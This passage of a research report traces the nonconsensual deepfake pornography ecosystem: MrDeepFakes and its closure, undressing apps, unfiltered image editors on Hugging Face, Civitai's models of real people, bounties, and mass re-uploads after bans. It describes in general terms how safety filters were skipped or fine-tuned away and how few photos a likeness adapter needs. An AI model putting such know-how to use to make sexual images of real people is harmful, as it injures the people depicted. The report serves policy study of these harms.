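Han and colleagues judge that changes like this make deepfakes significantly more costly to create and may deter people with less money or skill. They call the evidence anecdotal, and nobody counted how many people gave up. The ban did not stop the site from growing. Public requests for videos more than tripled between 2021 and the crawl in late 2023, and some of those buyers may have been people who could no longer make their own. Still, Google had more power to restrict users than FaceSwap's developers did, because the work ran on Google's machines, where it could keep looking for forbidden uses and interrupt them.

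In August 2024, six years after DeepFaceLab first appeared, GitHub disabled the program's repository for violating the site's terms of service. Forum members had linked to the repository 203 times. Disabling it made the program harder for newcomers to find, but copies already downloaded still worked. The crawl had ended nine months earlier, so it does not cover what happened next.

### The closure in May 2025

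In early May 2025, a notice replaced the site. According to the text reproduced in NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025), a "critical service provider" had withdrawn permanently and data loss had made it impossible to continue. The operators said they would not relaunch the site and that any site claiming to be MrDeepFakes would be fake. 404 Media's *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet* reported that the provider's identity and its reasons for withdrawing were unknown.

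About a week before the shutdown, the US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act, a law against NCII, though CBS News, in *AI-generated porn site Mr. Deepfakes shuts down*, could not establish a connection. Journalists had also approached a Canadian pharmacist for comment shortly before the site closed. Bellingcat (2025), an investigative group working with Canada's public broadcaster CBC and two Danish outlets, identified him as a major figure behind the site and thought, from the timing, that the closure seemed related to its investigation. The Logic's *Ontario pharmacist is behind notorious AI-generated porn site* summarised CBC's report more bluntly, saying that he had run the site. Either event could have alarmed a provider, but neither the shutdown notice nor the reporting establishes that either did.

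Some of the site's staff may have been ready to stop. When members asked in February 2024 what a federal ban would mean, one replied that it would be a chance to do something else in life without feeling bad about quitting.

The site's videos, guides and years of answered questions went offline together. Henry Ajder, a deepfake expert, told CBS News that it was the "central node" of deepfake abuse. He expected its users to scatter to less mainstream platforms such as Telegram, and doubted that any replacement would be as big or prominent.

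### Where the activity went

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, looked for the effects on 4chan and two pornography sites, which they call A and B to avoid advertising them. For each site, they estimated how much deepfake activity there would have been if the House had not passed the Act and MrDeepFakes had not closed. They combined the figures for other kinds of pornography on the same site, weighted so that together they matched deepfake activity in the months before. They then compared the estimate with what people posted up to the end of September 2025.

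Posting rose above the estimate on all three sites. The deepfake section of site A had on average 737 more posts a week than expected and 111 more people who were new or returning after a break of at least two months. Site B had about 103 more posts a week labelled as AI-generated than expected, but posts labelled "fakes" or "celebrities" showed no significant change. A 4chan board for sexual requests had about 3,294 more posts a week than expected.

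It is less certain that these were MrDeepFakes users looking for a new site. The rise on site A began in mid-March, about seven weeks before the closure. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that people may have been anticipating the American law or reacting to the enforcement of a British one. 4chan had been offline for eleven days in April. The comparison there also involved only ten boards, so a result as extreme as this one would occur by chance one time in ten. AI tools were also getting easier to use, which would increase deepfakes but not other pornography. The researchers did not follow individual users between sites. Their figures are good evidence that deepfake activity on these sites did not fall, but weaker evidence of displacement, the movement of users or material from a closed site to others.

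If people did move, the change may have put different people at risk. MrDeepFakes was mainly about celebrities. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan board and classed 86.1% as requests for synthetic sexual images. Most of these requests were for images of private individuals, whom the posters often described as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates.

None of the three sites was new. Site A's deepfake section already had 12,151 contributors, more than six times as many as had ever uploaded a video to MrDeepFakes. Former members therefore had large audiences elsewhere, but the study counted only posts and requests, so it can't show whether anyone rebuilt the library of guides or went back to answering beginners' questions. Some of that teaching now happens in Telegram groups, where users help each other make sexual images with the chatbot Grok, according to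 *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026). People also needed less teaching than before. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* counted the forum's closure as progress against distributing such images but found that making them was as easy as ever.

### The seizures of 2026

In June 2026, U.S. federal agents seized two deepfake domains that had carried hundreds of thousands of images and videos of famous women. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of New Jersey described this in *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women* as the first such seizure under the Take It Down Act. Italian police had alerted the American authorities, who passed evidence to France, where police arrested someone in Nice.

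On 14 September, Manhattan District Attorney Alvin Bragg announced the seizure of 12 more domains under a court order. The sites had published and sold sexual deepfakes of about 1,200 people, most of them women in public life, according to his office's statement, *Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites* (2026). The office called this the largest known seizure of celebrity deepfake sites. It is unclear whether former members of MrDeepFakes had joined any of these sites.

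Lane (2026) reported in *Manhattan DA seizes 12 deepfake porn sites* that the case began with a complaint from a woman who had found images of herself. Bragg, the Manhattan district attorney, relied on a state law under which publishing such an image can be a misdemeanour, punishable by up to a year in jail. He had charged nobody at the time and acknowledged that many similar sites were still running. He was interested in the companies that host them, which he called a "very consequential place" to start. In *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites*, Cole (2026) quotes Bragg as saying that his office can act against a site based outside New York as long as people in Manhattan can open it.

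Seizing a domain takes away a site's address but not necessarily its files, so an operator who still has them can reopen the site under another name. The Manhattan District Attorney's Office has said it will keep watching for attempts to do so.

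## DeepNude and the undressing apps, 2019–2026

Making a deepfake with the tools popular on MrDeepFakes required time, a good graphics card and a large collection of pictures. An undressing app, also called a nudification app, makes a fake nude from just one photograph of a clothed person. DeepNude, which an anonymous programmer released for home computers in June 2019, was the first to become widely known.

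### DeepNude and its copies

Samantha Cole reported on DeepNude for Vice on 26 June 2019. The free version put a large watermark across its pictures, and the $50 version had only a small label that was easy to remove. The maker withdrew the program the next day. He wrote that he had expected to sell a few copies a month, and that with so many people using it, the chance of misuse was too high. DeepNude worked only on women because its training pictures showed only women, according to *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), a report by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies online harms.

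DeepNude ran on the user's own machine, so anyone who had downloaded it could keep using and sharing it. Its maker admitted that copies would circulate. Programmers soon posted versions on GitHub, which began removing them in July 2019. In October 2020, Sensity, a company that monitored deepfakes, described a bot (an automated account) on the messaging service Telegram that it believed ran an open-source version of DeepNude. By Sensity's count, the bot's users had publicly shared fake nudes of more than 100,000 women by the end of July 2020.

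The bot was easier to use than the original because users did not have to install anything. The maker's decision ended his sales and probably put off some people who would have bought the program that week, but it did not stop others from developing the idea further. He may not have been the first to sell such pictures. According to USENIX, whose conference included the MrDeepFakes study, some websites claim in their advertising to have sold AI-generated nudes since 2018.

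### From a program to a paid service

In 2023, the research company Graphika found that the trade had shifted from custom work on niche forums to automated online businesses. It counted 34 providers with 24 million visitors in one month. ISD, which cites those figures, found 181 sites in March 2026 that could turn an uploaded picture of a real person into a sexual one. Together, the sites averaged 40.1 million visitors a month. The market has almost certainly grown, but the two surveys are not directly comparable. ISD included face-swapping sites and general image editors that lacked safeguards, and its total probably counts a person once for each site they used.

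Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues made the first systematic comparison of these sites in *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (2025). They collected names from campaign groups and from articles ranking the "top" apps until they found no new ones, which gave them 24 sites. Twenty were still online in July 2024. They went through each site as a new customer would and recorded its advertising, its requirements for users and its prices. They uploaded no photographs because they thought it unethical to send anyone's picture to such a business. Their results therefore describe what the sites advertised, which may be better than what they delivered.

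Nineteen of the 20 sites specialised in undressing women. Ten stated that users needed the consent of the person in the picture, but three mentioned it only in their terms of service, and none verified it. Only seven required the person pictured to be an adult, in their terms of service. Nine offered to put the person into a sexual scene.

On the 19 automated sites, a picture cost an average of $0.31 on the cheapest paid plan, with prices from $0.06 to $1. The other site charged $20 for a picture that a human "expert" made with AI tools. A custom video on MrDeepFakes had cost an average of $87.50. A video takes more work than a still image, but the automated sites had still made this kind of abuse much cheaper.

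Members of the older forums had mostly spread tools without pay, but eight sites ran affiliate schemes that paid people to promote them. The six that disclosed their terms gave affiliates between 25% and 50% of the revenue from customers they brought in. Five sites gave any user free credits for a referral, and Medeiros and colleagues found people sharing referral codes on Reddit.

Niche forums and chat groups now seem to send these businesses little traffic directly. ISD examined 161 million visits to the ten largest sites between December 2025 and February 2026. About 52% came from people who went straight to the address and 25% from unpaid search results. Social media accounted for less than 4%. YouTube was the largest social media source, with 1.82 million visits, while Discord accounted for about 47,000. These figures may understate the forums' influence, because someone who reads about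 a site in a chat group and then types in its address counts as a direct visitor.

### Who runs the apps, and on which models

Most operators are anonymous. ISD found that small clusters of operators, with shared hosting and branding, often ran several sites. Five of the sites that Gibson and colleagues studied also sold other businesses access to their model, for $20 to $299, to offer under a different name. So there are probably far fewer separate tools than websites, and someone can open an undressing site without knowing how to build or adapt a model.

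Gibson and colleagues suggest pressuring payment companies. They cite a spam network that collapsed after researchers identified the three banks handling its profits. But 17 of the 20 undressing sites accepted cryptocurrency, and five accepted nothing else. ISD followed payments on 28 sites and found that some "pay by card" options went through cryptocurrency firms. Many Telegram bots take only Telegram's own currency or other in-app payments. People buy that currency through Apple's and Google's app stores, although both companies prohibit apps that make non-consensual nudes.

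Researchers generally think the sites depend on open-weight models. ISD says they typically build on Stable Diffusion or Flux, another open image generator, and *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) describes more than 200 such services as built on open-source models. Gibson and colleagues found the same claim on many of the sites they visited. This is plausible, since an operator who rents a large company's hosted model risks losing access. But these studies did not examine the software on the operators' servers, so nobody knows what share of the sites use open models or how many use variants made by hobbyists. Any site that really was selling nudes in 2018 must have started with something else, because Stable Diffusion did not appear until 2022.

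### Sexual image services on Fiverr

Evidence about tools is better on Fiverr, a large freelance marketplace, because sellers there often name the software they use. Dawoud, Cuevas and Sundara Raman, in *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* (2026), searched Fiverr's public listings in November 2025 with 21 terms related to sexual AI content. They found 810 candidate listings, and a language model classed 593 as offering sexual material, which Fiverr prohibits. For comparison, they collected 1,028 listings from four ordinary categories and found that 32 of those listings also offered sexual material.

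The researchers checked the language model's labels by reading 200 listings themselves. The model had not wrongly labelled any listing as sexual, but it had missed more than a quarter of the sexual ones, often because only the sample pictures showed what they were. The true number is therefore probably higher.

Of the sexual listings, 24.3% named Stable Diffusion, more than any other tool. Only 4.2% named Midjourney, a hosted image generator with its own content rules, compared with 47.4% of the listings for ordinary AI art. Sellers of sexual images evidently prefer tools they can run and alter themselves.

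It is harder to say how much of this trade is abusive. Dawoud and colleagues report that 82.8% of the sexual listings had "deepfake-enabling" features, but the language model applied this label broadly, to anything from face swaps to custom characters. More than half of the listings mentioned OnlyFans, a subscription site known for pornography, and many offered to create an invented "AI influencer", which need not involve a real person. By a narrower measure, 22% offered to train a custom model, mentioned customers' reference photos, or both, though even those services have consensual uses.

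Custom training accounted for most of that group, at 20.7% of the sexual listings. Dawoud and colleagues say nobody had previously documented it as a commercial service. Hobbyists had taught each other to make adapters for free, and customers could now pay someone to make them.

About 75% of the sellers had joined Fiverr in 2025, compared with 28% in the ordinary AI categories. The researchers suggest that the closure of MrDeepFakes in May 2025 may have contributed, since more sellers joined in July and August. But they did not trace any seller to the forum, and more than half of the sexual listings had not yet made a sale. Many of the new sellers may just have been trying out a fashionable business.

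### General image editors on Hugging Face

DeepNude's maker trained a model specifically for undressing, whereas many newer models edit a picture according to a written instruction, such as to remove the background or change someone's clothes. In July 2026, the European non-profit AI Forensics published *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a study of such models on Hugging Face, where users can run them in a web browser through small hosted apps called Spaces. Bouchaud and Semenzin identified the models behind the most prominent image-editing Spaces and gave each the same plain request to undress a woman in an AI-generated picture. Seven of the nine complied. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests, according to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026).

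Bouchaud and Semenzin also used a language model to review the code of nearly 500 popular Spaces that produced images or video. About 3% checked their output for forbidden material, mostly with a ready-made filter for Stable Diffusion, and none checked what users typed or uploaded. The method could have missed moderation by outside services the Spaces relied on, but the nine-model test suggests that little such moderation was working.

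To see what people wanted from these tools, the researchers set up their own image-editing Spaces, with nothing to suggest a sexual purpose. The Spaces recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week they received 1,081 different submissions, 73% of them sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% were to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture, and 6.7% involved a minor. Only 3.6% of all requests involved a recognisable public figure.

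These are shares of requests, not people. Someone who got an error may have reworded the request and tried again, and the researchers kept no account data that would reveal this. They also could not tell how many of the pictures showed real people. Bouchaud and Semenzin call 73% a lower bound because they did not advertise their Spaces as sexual. But people whose requests Gemini or ChatGPT refused may be especially likely to try Hugging Face, so the share could be lower on other image editors.

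Hugging Face prohibits sexual content made without explicit consent. In a letter published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Margaret Hassan quotes the company's reply as reported by WIRED. Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in safeguards among some developers of image-editing tools and said it was working on the problem. It also said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible, and Hassan asked whether it had ever tried. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that France's high commissioner for children referred the findings to the European Commission, the French police's reporting service for online crime and the country's media regulator.

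On 5 August, AI Forensics announced a prototype that automatically finds Spaces capable of making such images. The prototype suggests that Hugging Face could find the worst Spaces and require their developers to add a filter. As the host, the company can also shut Spaces down. The prototype doesn't refute the company's reply, because testing an app occasionally is much easier than checking every picture it makes.

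### Whether specialist work still matters

General models have made much of the specialist work behind a basic fake nude unnecessary. Grok, the chatbot built into X, is the clearest case because users needed no hobbyist's model. ISD found more than 428,000 posts between November 2025 and 1 April 2026 that asked Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance, most of them from late December to 11 January. X's sister company xAI restricted the feature to paying users on 9 January and added safeguards five days later. Grok then appeared to stop complying, although people still posted more than 15,000 such requests in March.

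The people who build apps around an open-weight editor decide whether to add a filter, and most of those on Hugging Face had not added one. Hobbyists can therefore spread the capability just by packaging a general model to run in a browser.

Specialist models still exist. Bouchaud and Semenzin found some on Hugging Face designed specifically to undress people, along with posts comparing the quality and cost of rival services. Hobbyists also still re-upload models of particular people to the site. A general editor that makes a fake nude once may not be able to produce a convincing likeness repeatedly, or every scene a customer wants. The Fiverr sellers who charge for custom training evidently expect some people to want more than a general editor provides.

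### The EU and UK bans

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added a ban on undressing tools to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The ban covers realistic images, video or audio that expose an identifiable person's intimate parts or show them in sexually explicit activity without their explicit consent. A second ban covers child sexual abuse material. Both were due to apply from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. Older systems are not exempt, according to *EU AI Act prohibited practices*.

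A provider may not put a system on the EU market if the system's purpose is to make such material. A provider also may not release a general system if people can foreseeably and repeatedly make the material with it and the provider has not taken "reasonable and adequate" measures to prevent this. The first rule would cover DeepNude, and the second probably covers an image editor that undresses people on a plain request. The ban also applies to deployers, the Act's term for those who use a system, but only if they use it to make such material. The 2024 Act's definition of a deployer excludes purely personal use, so ordinary criminal law may remain the main way to pursue individuals.

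The ban is harder to apply to open-weight models. Providers must account for foreseeable ways around their safeguards, but only those that need no "significant technical modification". This suggests that a developer would not automatically be liable if someone fine-tuned the safeguards away, though anyone who then offered the altered system to others could be. The Act also distinguishes a system from the model inside it, so it is less clear how the ban applies to someone who uploads only weights or an adapter.

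The UK's Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, makes it an offence to create or distribute undressing tools, according to the law firm Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026*. *Online Safety*, a briefing by the law firm Osborne Clarke, adds that the new offences apply to companies as well as individuals. The starting date is less certain. Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) said the Act would take effect on 29 June, but in late June Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* described the ban on distributing the tools as "pending implementation". Creating the images themselves was already illegal in the UK.

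## Civitai and custom models of real people, 2022–2025

Many undressing sites probably run on Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights the start-up Stability AI published on 22 August 2022. It turns a written description into a picture and is small enough to run on a good home computer. That November, Civitai opened as a model hub where hobbyists could share their own variants of Stable Diffusion. Tens of thousands of these variants were made to generate likenesses of real people.

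### The licence and the safety filter

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model. To train one, developers add random noise to captioned pictures. A noisy picture is

x_noisy = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε

where x is the original, ε is the noise, and a runs from 1 (a clean picture) down to 0 (nothing but noise). The model learns to estimate ε from the noisy picture and its caption. To make a new picture, it starts with pure noise and removes its estimate a little at a time, guided by the user's text. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the picture, so it needed only 6.9 GB of memory on a graphics card.

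The safety filter was a separate program that checked each picture and removed unsuitable ones. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* noted that the filter was on by default and that users could "readily" adjust it. Users could also skip it without changing the model's weights, because it ran only after the model had generated the picture.

The licence allowed commercial use and made the user responsible for acting ethically and legally. Its restrictions covered breaking the law, generating false information and discriminating against people, according to Willison (2022), a programmer who wrote about the release a week later. Anyone who passed the model on had to include the licence. Because people downloaded the model, Stability AI could not check whether they obeyed the licence.

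The filter had little chance to restrain users, though nobody counted how many switched it off. Stability AI had planned to give the weights to approved applicants on 22 August, but someone leaked them a few days earlier, according to Casper, Christoffersen and Yew, three MIT researchers who criticised the release in 2022. People soon used the model and fine-tuned versions of it to make pornography, and Reddit had banned at least three subreddits for such images by the time the researchers wrote.

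The same researchers found no clear case of anyone getting particularly offensive pictures from DALL-E 2, the hosted generator that OpenAI had announced that April. OpenAI filtered requests and pictures and suspended users who kept trying. The evidence was anecdotal, mostly Reddit posts by frustrated users, but it fits the general pattern that hosted models are harder to misuse than downloaded ones.

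### Version 2 and the people who kept version 1

With version 2, released in late November 2022, Stability AI moved the safeguard into the weights by training the model on pictures from which a filter had removed adult content. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* quotes the company's founder, Emad Mostaque, as telling users, "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model." (NSFW, "not safe for work", mostly means sexual.) A model that has learned both can combine them to make sexual images of children, so the company had to exclude one.

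Version 2 was also worse at imitating celebrities and named artists. Mostaque said the company had not removed them on purpose. It had replaced the text encoder, the component that converts a user's words into numbers, and the new one had been trained on fewer of those names. In *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology is like a sprint*, Meyer (2022) thought it reasonable to assume that the company also wanted to avoid lawsuits.

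Some users accused Stability AI of censorship. A moderator of a community for sexual AI images argued that nobody restricts what artists can draw with a brush, and the community planned to raise money for unrestricted models of its own. Mostaque replied that people could fine-tune the missing material back in. He compared the model to a pizza base that users could top as they liked.

Some of the dissatisfaction was unrelated to pornography. The filter had also removed many harmless pictures of people from the training data, which made it harder to generate good ones. Stability AI announced in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that it had listened to its users and trained the model further with a less aggressive filter, which still removed adult content.

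Users who disliked version 2 could keep using version 1, and many seem to have done so. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that version 1.5, released shortly before version 2, still had more than 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face about two years later. At least 19 of the 30 most downloaded adapters that Wagner and Cetinic listed from Civitai in January 2025 were for version 1.5.

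Version 1.5 was also better at drawing people, so these figures don't show that people stayed with it for the pornography. An adapter works only with the base model it was made for or a close relative, so each new adapter for version 1.5 gave newcomers another reason to choose that version.

Filtering the training data may be the most promising safeguard for an open-weight model, but Stability AI did this for Stable Diffusion 2 three months after publishing a capable model without it. The filtering could restrain only people who chose to use version 2. Common Sense Media's *Stable Diffusion* likewise says that people could remove the protections in a July 2023 update or avoid them by using an older version.

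### How Civitai organised the work

Civitai built a business on hosting what hobbyists made with these models. It raised more than $5 million, partly from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and by November 2024 it had about 3 million registered users and at least 12 million visitors a month, according to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026). *Civiverse* (De Rosa Palmini, Wagner and Cetinic, 2024) found that users posted about 13,000 pictures a day in October 2023 and more than 120,000 on one day in June 2024.

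Civitai users uploaded adapters they had trained, along with descriptions, tags and sample pictures, and the site recorded each adapter's downloads and likes. Many pictures on the site also listed the text prompt, model and adapters used to make them, so a visitor who liked one could find the same tools. Civitai also ran an online generator for people without a suitable graphics card, and users voted on which models it should feature.

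Civitai had its own currency, Buzz, which cost a dollar per thousand. Users could tip one another in Buzz, and leaderboards ranked the most successful creators, with a separate one for makers of celebrity models. Hawkins and colleagues calculate that all the models tagged "Celebrity" had earned a total of about $1,500 in tips, or roughly four cents per model. Some uploaders may have earned more elsewhere, but most were probably working for recognition or for fun.

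Much of what they shared was harmless. Creators had tagged half of all models "character" and about a third "anime". Ten of the 30 most downloaded adapters were small files that steer a model away from common faults, such as badly drawn hands. Others added detail or imitated line art, Chinese ink painting or 3D rendering. Several of the rest were pornographic, and one had a name that advertised undressing.

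### Forty million pictures

Wagner and Cetinic conducted the broadest study of Civitai, collecting the records of 40.6 million pictures and 231,252 models published between late 2022 and the end of 2024. The share of pictures that Civitai rated NSFW rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024.

Software assigned many of these ratings, and such software wrongly flags pictures of women more often than pictures of men. This bias makes the exact percentages doubtful, but it probably can't explain a doubling. The data cover only pictures that people posted.

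Wagner and Cetinic suggest that Civitai's rewards helped cause the rise, since sexual material attracts attention, which brought users standing and Buzz. This is plausible, but the study did not test it. The big hosted generators refused sexual requests, so people who wanted sexual images had good reason to gather on Civitai regardless of its rewards.

The researchers also found that hobbyists' variants often produced nude images of women when the prompt hadn't asked for nudity. They gave the ten most popular complete models the one-word prompts "woman" and "man", with identical settings. Most of the women were nude, while the men were often in professional clothes. Stability AI's own models had a similar but weaker bias. The test was small and used only one random starting point, so it illustrates the bias but can't measure it precisely.

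The way people label their training pictures may be part of the cause. An adapter learns from captioned pictures, and most hobbyists use software to write the captions. Wagner and Cetinic examined the 40,000 most downloaded models and could identify the captioning software for about 11,000. More than 70% of the adapters matched software that had learned its vocabulary from an anime image board that uses many sexual terms. About half of the adapters with readable captions contained at least one such term. Someone who wanted an innocent adapter could easily end up using these labels, because popular training programs included the software.

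### Bounties

In autumn 2023 Civitai introduced bounties, public requests with a reward in Buzz for the best entry. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* reported that many early bounties asked for models of celebrities and influencers, nearly all women, and that at least one asked for a model of a private person with no significant online presence. An Instagram influencer who was the subject of a bounty said she did not know what she could do about it.

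Ghosh and colleagues collected 4,847 bounties from 15 October 2023 to 30 January 2025. They treated a bounty as NSFW if Civitai had given any of its sample pictures an adult rating. They then used a language model to sort the others by theme and found more sexual requests. A person checked every bounty the model identified as a request for a real individual.

About 62% of the bounties were for an adapter and 30% were for finished pictures. An adapter is worth more to a buyer, who can reuse it. Somebody won the reward in 84% of all cases. NSFW requests made up 48% of the total, and more than half of each week's requests by September 2024. The average reward was $6.00 for NSFW requests and $5.30 for the rest. Some requesters also discussed paying people outside the system, so the real sums were higher. Even so, an adapter that could produce any number of pictures cost far less than a single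 custom video on MrDeepFakes.

Only 323 bounties, or 6.7%, asked for a real person, and 289 of those were for women. The researchers classed 24 of the 323 as NSFW. That number is probably too low, because the language model would not process explicit pictures and classified those bounties by their titles and descriptions alone. It could have missed a request that showed a face without naming anyone. A bounty with innocent samples could also lead to an adapter that someone then used for pornography.

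Four requesters said the person was themselves or their spouse. One of them said so only after other users questioned the request, and neither Civitai nor the person who took the job could check.

Civitai marked some of these pages with a notice that allowed only work-safe pictures and told the person depicted how to ask for removal. The notice appeared on 14 of the 24 NSFW requests for real people (58%), compared with 86% of the other requests for real people. In August 2024 the site banned bounties for real people, but Ghosh and colleagues still found some afterwards. It banned all models of real people in May 2025.

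### How many models imitated real people

Far more people made such models without being asked. Hawkins and colleagues found 34,439 models on Civitai that their creators had tagged "Celebrity" up to December 2024, with 14.9 million downloads in total. An early look at the tag showed that nearly all these models were meant to produce realistic pictures of identifiable people. The count depends on creators tagging honestly, but Wagner and Cetinic found almost the same number, 33,804 adapters, using a separate marker for models of real people in Civitai's records.

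Only 2,804 accounts had published all the Celebrity models. One account had uploaded 975 of them, while half of the accounts had uploaded just one each. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that banning the most active uploaders could help limit new uploads, and such bans probably would have slowed the collection's growth.

For closer study, the researchers selected 15,349 variants from Civitai and Hugging Face whose names included Stable Diffusion or Flux, a newer open image generator. They excluded those with few downloads and labelled the rest by hand. Of these, 2,083 imitated real people, and 96% of those depicted women. Reports often apply that percentage to the whole collection of nearly 35,000, which nobody has checked by hand. The true figure is probably close to 96%, since 97 of the 100 most downloaded Celebrity models also depicted women.

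Civitai hosted 1,886 of the 2,083 models. Hugging Face's rules prohibited content about people who had not consented to it. Civitai prohibited only sexual or suggestive depictions of real people, so a model of a real person could stay up as long as its sample pictures were neither. The rule had no effect on what users made with the model at home.

Flux, a general-purpose model, came out in August 2024, and within weeks hobbyists were also using it to make models of real people. Uploads of Celebrity models jumped around the same time, reaching almost 2,400 in December. In the hand-labelled set, 29% of Flux variants imitated real people, compared with 7% of Stable Diffusion variants. Hawkins and colleagues attribute this to Flux's better pictures and cheaper fine-tuning.

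### What the downloads show

The Celebrity models averaged about 433 downloads each. The top 100 accounted for about a tenth of those downloads, so demand extended well beyond a few film stars. The downloads are good evidence that many people could find these models and wanted them.

Download counts are poor evidence of how much abuse followed. One person may have downloaded hundreds of models and used none of them, or downloaded each new version of the same one. Hawkins and colleagues made no pictures with the models, for ethical reasons, so they can't tell how many worked well or how many people used them for pornography. Creators had tagged 14.5% of the Celebrity models "sexy" and only 0.2% "nude", but Civitai's rules gave them a strong reason to avoid the "nude" tag.

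Download counts can also understate the harm, because a single copy can make unlimited pictures and its owner can share it without Civitai knowing. Neither study covers adapters that people trained and kept for themselves.

A count of the people depicted may be more useful. Wagner and Cetinic had three language models identify the subject of each adapter, and kept an answer only if at least two models agreed on the name and country and all three agreed on gender. This left 8,243 people. Acting was the most common profession among both women and men. The method works only for people with a public record, so it would miss a classmate or a former girlfriend.

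### Twenty pictures instead of thousands

Many creators on Civitai said they had trained an adapter on as few as 20 pictures of a person, although some of the most popular adapters used about 200. Casper, Christoffersen and Yew put the minimum for another fine-tuning method at three to five pictures. Moderators at MrDeepFakes had recommended thousands for a face swap.

The main reason is that an adapter builds on a model that can already draw faces. The face-swapping programs of 2018 had to learn how a face looked, including in profile or in shadow, from the pictures their users supplied. Stable Diffusion had learned how faces look in general from its training data, so an adapter needs to add only what distinguishes one person from everyone else.

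The comparison exaggerates the progress, however, because a still picture is easier to make than a video. One minute of video has about 1,500 frames, and the face has to remain recognisable in all of them while following someone else's movements. The user of an adapter can make fifty pictures and keep the best one. DeepNude, a tool for still pictures, needed only one photograph in 2019, but it could only alter that photograph, while an adapter can put the person into any scene the user describes.

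Training an adapter still took some equipment. One video tutorial advertised training in 15 minutes with 24 GB of graphics memory, which only the most expensive home cards had. But people without such a card could post a bounty for an adapter, and if the subject was a celebrity, they could usually download an existing one.

Many ordinary social media accounts contain 20 usable photographs, so people who were not famous lost much of the protection that a shortage of pictures had given them on MrDeepFakes. Hawkins and colleagues found a model of someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers, but 71 of the 100 most downloaded Celebrity models were of actors, television performers and musicians. A public hub rewards creators for depicting people many visitors recognise. Someone who trains an adapter on a neighbour's photographs has little reason to publish it, so Civitai's records probably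 undercount models of people who are not famous.

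## After Civitai's ban: re-uploads and teaching threads, 2025–2026

For two and a half years, Civitai let users publish models of real people as long as the sample pictures were not sexual. In May 2025 it banned the models themselves. By then people had downloaded them millions of times, so the ban tested what a hub can achieve by removing files after they have spread.

### Payment processors and the ban

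Civitai was under pressure from payment processors, the companies that handle card payments. Early in May, it banned depictions of incest, self-harm and several fetishes. It also stopped creators from earning money with content showing real people and made that content harder to find, as 404 Media's *Civitai Is Banning AI Generated Incest and Diapers* reported. These changes did not satisfy its processor, which cut the site off. From 23 May, customers could no longer buy Buzz, the site's currency, or start new memberships, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*.

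Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025), dated 22 May, announced the ban on content depicting real people. The company told users that it needed the ban to continue talks with "specialist payment partners" and that it had to finish removing the content that week. It also cited the EU's AI Act and the US Take It Down Act, which President Trump had just signed.

New laws probably had less to do with Civitai's ban than pressure from payment processors did. The Take It Down Act punishes people who publish nonconsensual intimate images, not those who share models, and platforms had another year before they had to remove images on request. But the processors may have been reacting to the new laws, so the two causes are hard to separate.

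The ban covered all models and pictures based on real people, famous or private, even if the content was harmless. This included fan art of a film character that showed the actor's likeness, such as Harrison Ford as Indiana Jones. Civitai said it was working on ways to verify consent, which might let it bring some models back.

Wagner and Cetinic found that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people. Hawkins and colleagues had counted fewer up to December 2024, but at the rate users were then adding them, there would have been about 46,000 by May 2025. Some creators had not used the "Celebrity" tag, which may explain the remaining difference.

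Civitai still allowed pornographic models that depicted nobody real, except those its earlier rules already prohibited. Maiberg (2025), in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, described how people had combined two kinds of model on their own computers, one for a person's likeness and one for a sexual act. The ban removed only the likeness models, which users could replace by training new adapters. Maiberg also doubted that Civitai could keep out models of people who were not well known, because automated systems would not recognise them.

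### The copies on Hugging Face

Some users had started saving models before the ban. When Civitai first mentioned pressure from its payment processor, they set up a Discord server to archive the site, and by 27 May the server had more than 100 members. Civitai then made many models inaccessible sooner than they had expected. One member said they could not back up "many thousands" of models. In a Telegram channel devoted to non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), people urged each other to download what they could and complained that some models were already gone.

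By July the server had hundreds of members, and users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the deleted models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Some shared a program that copied models in batches. The copies had generic names such as "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not find them. The archivists had built a separate website that matched each deleted model to its copies and showed sample pictures.

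404 Media found the copies by searching that website for models on Wagner and Cetinic's list. The 5,000 copies were about a tenth of what Civitai had deleted, but the count includes only those the archivists had indexed. Far more must remain on private computers, given the millions of earlier downloads.

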